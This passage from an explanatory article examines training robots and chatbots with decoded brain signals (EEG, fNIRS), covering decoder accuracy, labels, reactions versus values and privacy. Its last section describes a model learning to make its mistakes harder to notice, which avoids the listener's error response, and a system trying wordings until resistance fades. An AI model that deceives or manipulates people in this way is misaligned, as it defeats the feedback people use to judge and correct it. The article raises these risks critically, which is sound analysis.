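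KAIST's announcement doesn't report the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy, or compare the method with having a person say what went wrong. Accuracy matters because a misread signal can do more harm than a missing one. If the decoder in the example mistakes "wrong method" for "wrong goal", the robot abandons the right goal and searches among nine wrong combinations. The simulated advantage will carry over to real use only if the simulated signals are wrong about as often as real ones.

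### Blood flow and robots

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures changes in blood flow by shining infrared light through the forehead. It tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely, but blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also tracks blood flow and covers the whole brain in more detail, but the person has to lie in a large scanner, which rules it out for everyday feedback.

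In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded fNIRS from 25 people who watched or steered three simulated agents: a robot arm that moved a cube, a lunar lander, and the bird in the game Flappy Bird. When people only watched, the researchers made the agent start failing partway through some attempts. A decoder then classified the agent's performance as good or bad from the recordings. The table gives the decoder's F1 scores for people who only watched. F1 takes both missed failures and false alarms into account, and guessing would score 0.50.

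| Task | People in the training data | New people | New people after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Lunar lander | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The decoder scored close to chance on people it hadn't trained on. Calibrating it with about 20% of a new person's labelled data raised the scores only a little above chance. The abstract reports that calibration improved the scores of such two-way decoders by 17%, but this is a relative increase from a score near 0.50.

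Even the figures in the first column may be too high. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about five to seven seconds that started one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If they assigned windows to the training and test sets at random, the training set would have contained near-copies of many test windows.

Boredom is another problem for feedback that is supposed to be effortless, because someone who has stopped paying attention won't react to a mistake. Participants described watching the lunar lander and Flappy Bird as "boring", and the researchers suspect that this weakened the signal.

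A follow-up paper, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 21 people to help train the simulated robot arm. The decoded signal helped most when it adjusted the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. It had little or no effect when it adjusted the reward itself, as a thumbs rating would. The gains shrank when the researchers added errors to the decoder's output, which suggests that the gains came from that output and not from another part of the method.

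But the decoder's output may not have reflected what people thought of the robot. The decoder learned from labels that a computer calculated by comparing each action with those of nearly optimal robots, and the team acknowledges that participants may have judged the robot differently. A developer who already has a nearly optimal robot could also train a new one to copy it, without recording anyone's brain activity.

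### Brain feedback for chatbots

Reinforcement learning from brain feedback would extend these methods to conversation, but it is only a proposal so far. A decoder would estimate a listener's mental state many times during an answer, and training would reward the model for keeping the listener in a desirable state, alongside other goals. Its proponents hope the model would keep its learned skills without further EEG, so only the people who help train it would need headsets. They have no results showing this yet, and they lack a large collection of natural conversations with matching brain recordings to train on.

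If the skills did carry over, developers would no longer have to persuade ordinary users to wear electrodes. But the model would then learn from a small group willing to wear them, whose reactions may differ from everyone else's.

### The labels behind the decoder

Brain signals don't come with labels, so researchers have had to take labels from other sources, such as button presses, existing sentiment labels or a computer's measure of good performance. A decoder trained on people's ratings can inherit their biases. If raters prefer flattery, the decoder will learn to treat the brain's response to flattery as a sign of a good answer.

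Harada and Oseki respond that developers could train a decoder on a small labelled set and then apply it to a much larger set of recordings. But in their own experiment, they trained the decoder on nine-tenths of the sentences and had it label the remaining tenth, rotating until it had labelled them all. Training it on one-tenth and labelling the rest would have been a fairer test of how much work the decoder could save.

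Differences between people further reduce the effort that brain signals save. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* points out that many earlier EEG systems needed calibration for each user, or had to keep adapting the decoder during use. A user who must first label dozens of examples is still making an effort, though if the calibration lasted, they would have to label less often than with thumbs.

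Noise is easier to control in a laboratory than in a home. Blinking, talking and clenching the jaw can produce larger voltages than the brain does. Software can remove some of this noise, and better headsets may help, but neither would fix missing or biased labels.

### Why a reaction is not a value

Even a perfect decoder would measure only how someone reacted, which can differ from what they want on reflection. According to KAIST, prediction errors arise when a person encounters something unexpected. A patient who learns that a favourite remedy doesn't work may well produce a prediction error, even though the answer is correct and the patient wanted the truth. A model trained to avoid such reactions would learn to confirm what people already believe.

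Thumbs have a similar weakness, but users can reconsider before pressing one. The patient who is disappointed by the answer can still decide that it was useful and press thumbs up. A decoder would record the disappointment before the patient decided. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a related distinction between having a desire and wanting to have it. His example was an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. A system that treated the craving as his preference would work against what he wants for himself.

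Defenders of brain signals can reply that stated preferences are unreliable too, and that a reaction is at least some evidence of what a person cares about. That is reasonable, but it supports using reactions as evidence for someone to check rather than as a reward. For instance, a chatbot could respond to a strong reaction by asking whether something was wrong. The user would then decide what counts as a mistake, but would also have to make some of the effort that passive interfaces were supposed to remove.

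The objection also matters less for simple physical tasks. Someone who wants water and sees a robot clear it away will probably still call that a mistake after thinking about it. KAIST's method is therefore easier to defend for a household robot than for a chatbot that gives medical or political advice. Its name, Neural Value Alignment, suggests something broader. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that papers on value alignment often define the term shallowly or not at all. This makes it easy to describe a method for detecting surprise as a method for learning values.

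### Privacy and manipulation

Like mouse movements, brain recordings can reveal things the user never meant to share. Even if nobody can read the person's thoughts, a strong response to the name of an illness or a politician could be informative. A company that keeps the raw data could also analyse it again years later with better decoders.

Some researchers want to extract more than reactions. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (Mao, Mørup and colleagues, 2026) is about matching EEG with text, and its co-authors include Xin Xu, the first author of the KAIST study, and Sang Wan Lee, who led it. Such attempts are a reason not to rely on today's technical limits to protect recordings made now, even though they don't prove that anyone can decipher thoughts reliably.

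Zander's podcast episode also covers the risk that social networks could exploit unconscious reactions to manipulate people, and Foresight Institute adds that regulation alone is unlikely to prevent it. The speed of the signal adds to the danger, because a system that reads a reaction within a second could try one wording after another within a single conversation until the listener's resistance fades, without the listener ever expressing an opinion.

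Manipulation could also emerge without anyone intending it. People produce an error response only to mistakes they notice, so a model can avoid the response by making fewer mistakes or by making them harder to notice. Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after training had made the answers more convincing, and they would presumably have produced no error response to the mistakes they missed. Decoding the signals on the headset and deleting the raw recordings wouldn't prevent this, because the model would still receive information about whether the listener had noticed a mistake, and this kind of manipulation requires nothing more.
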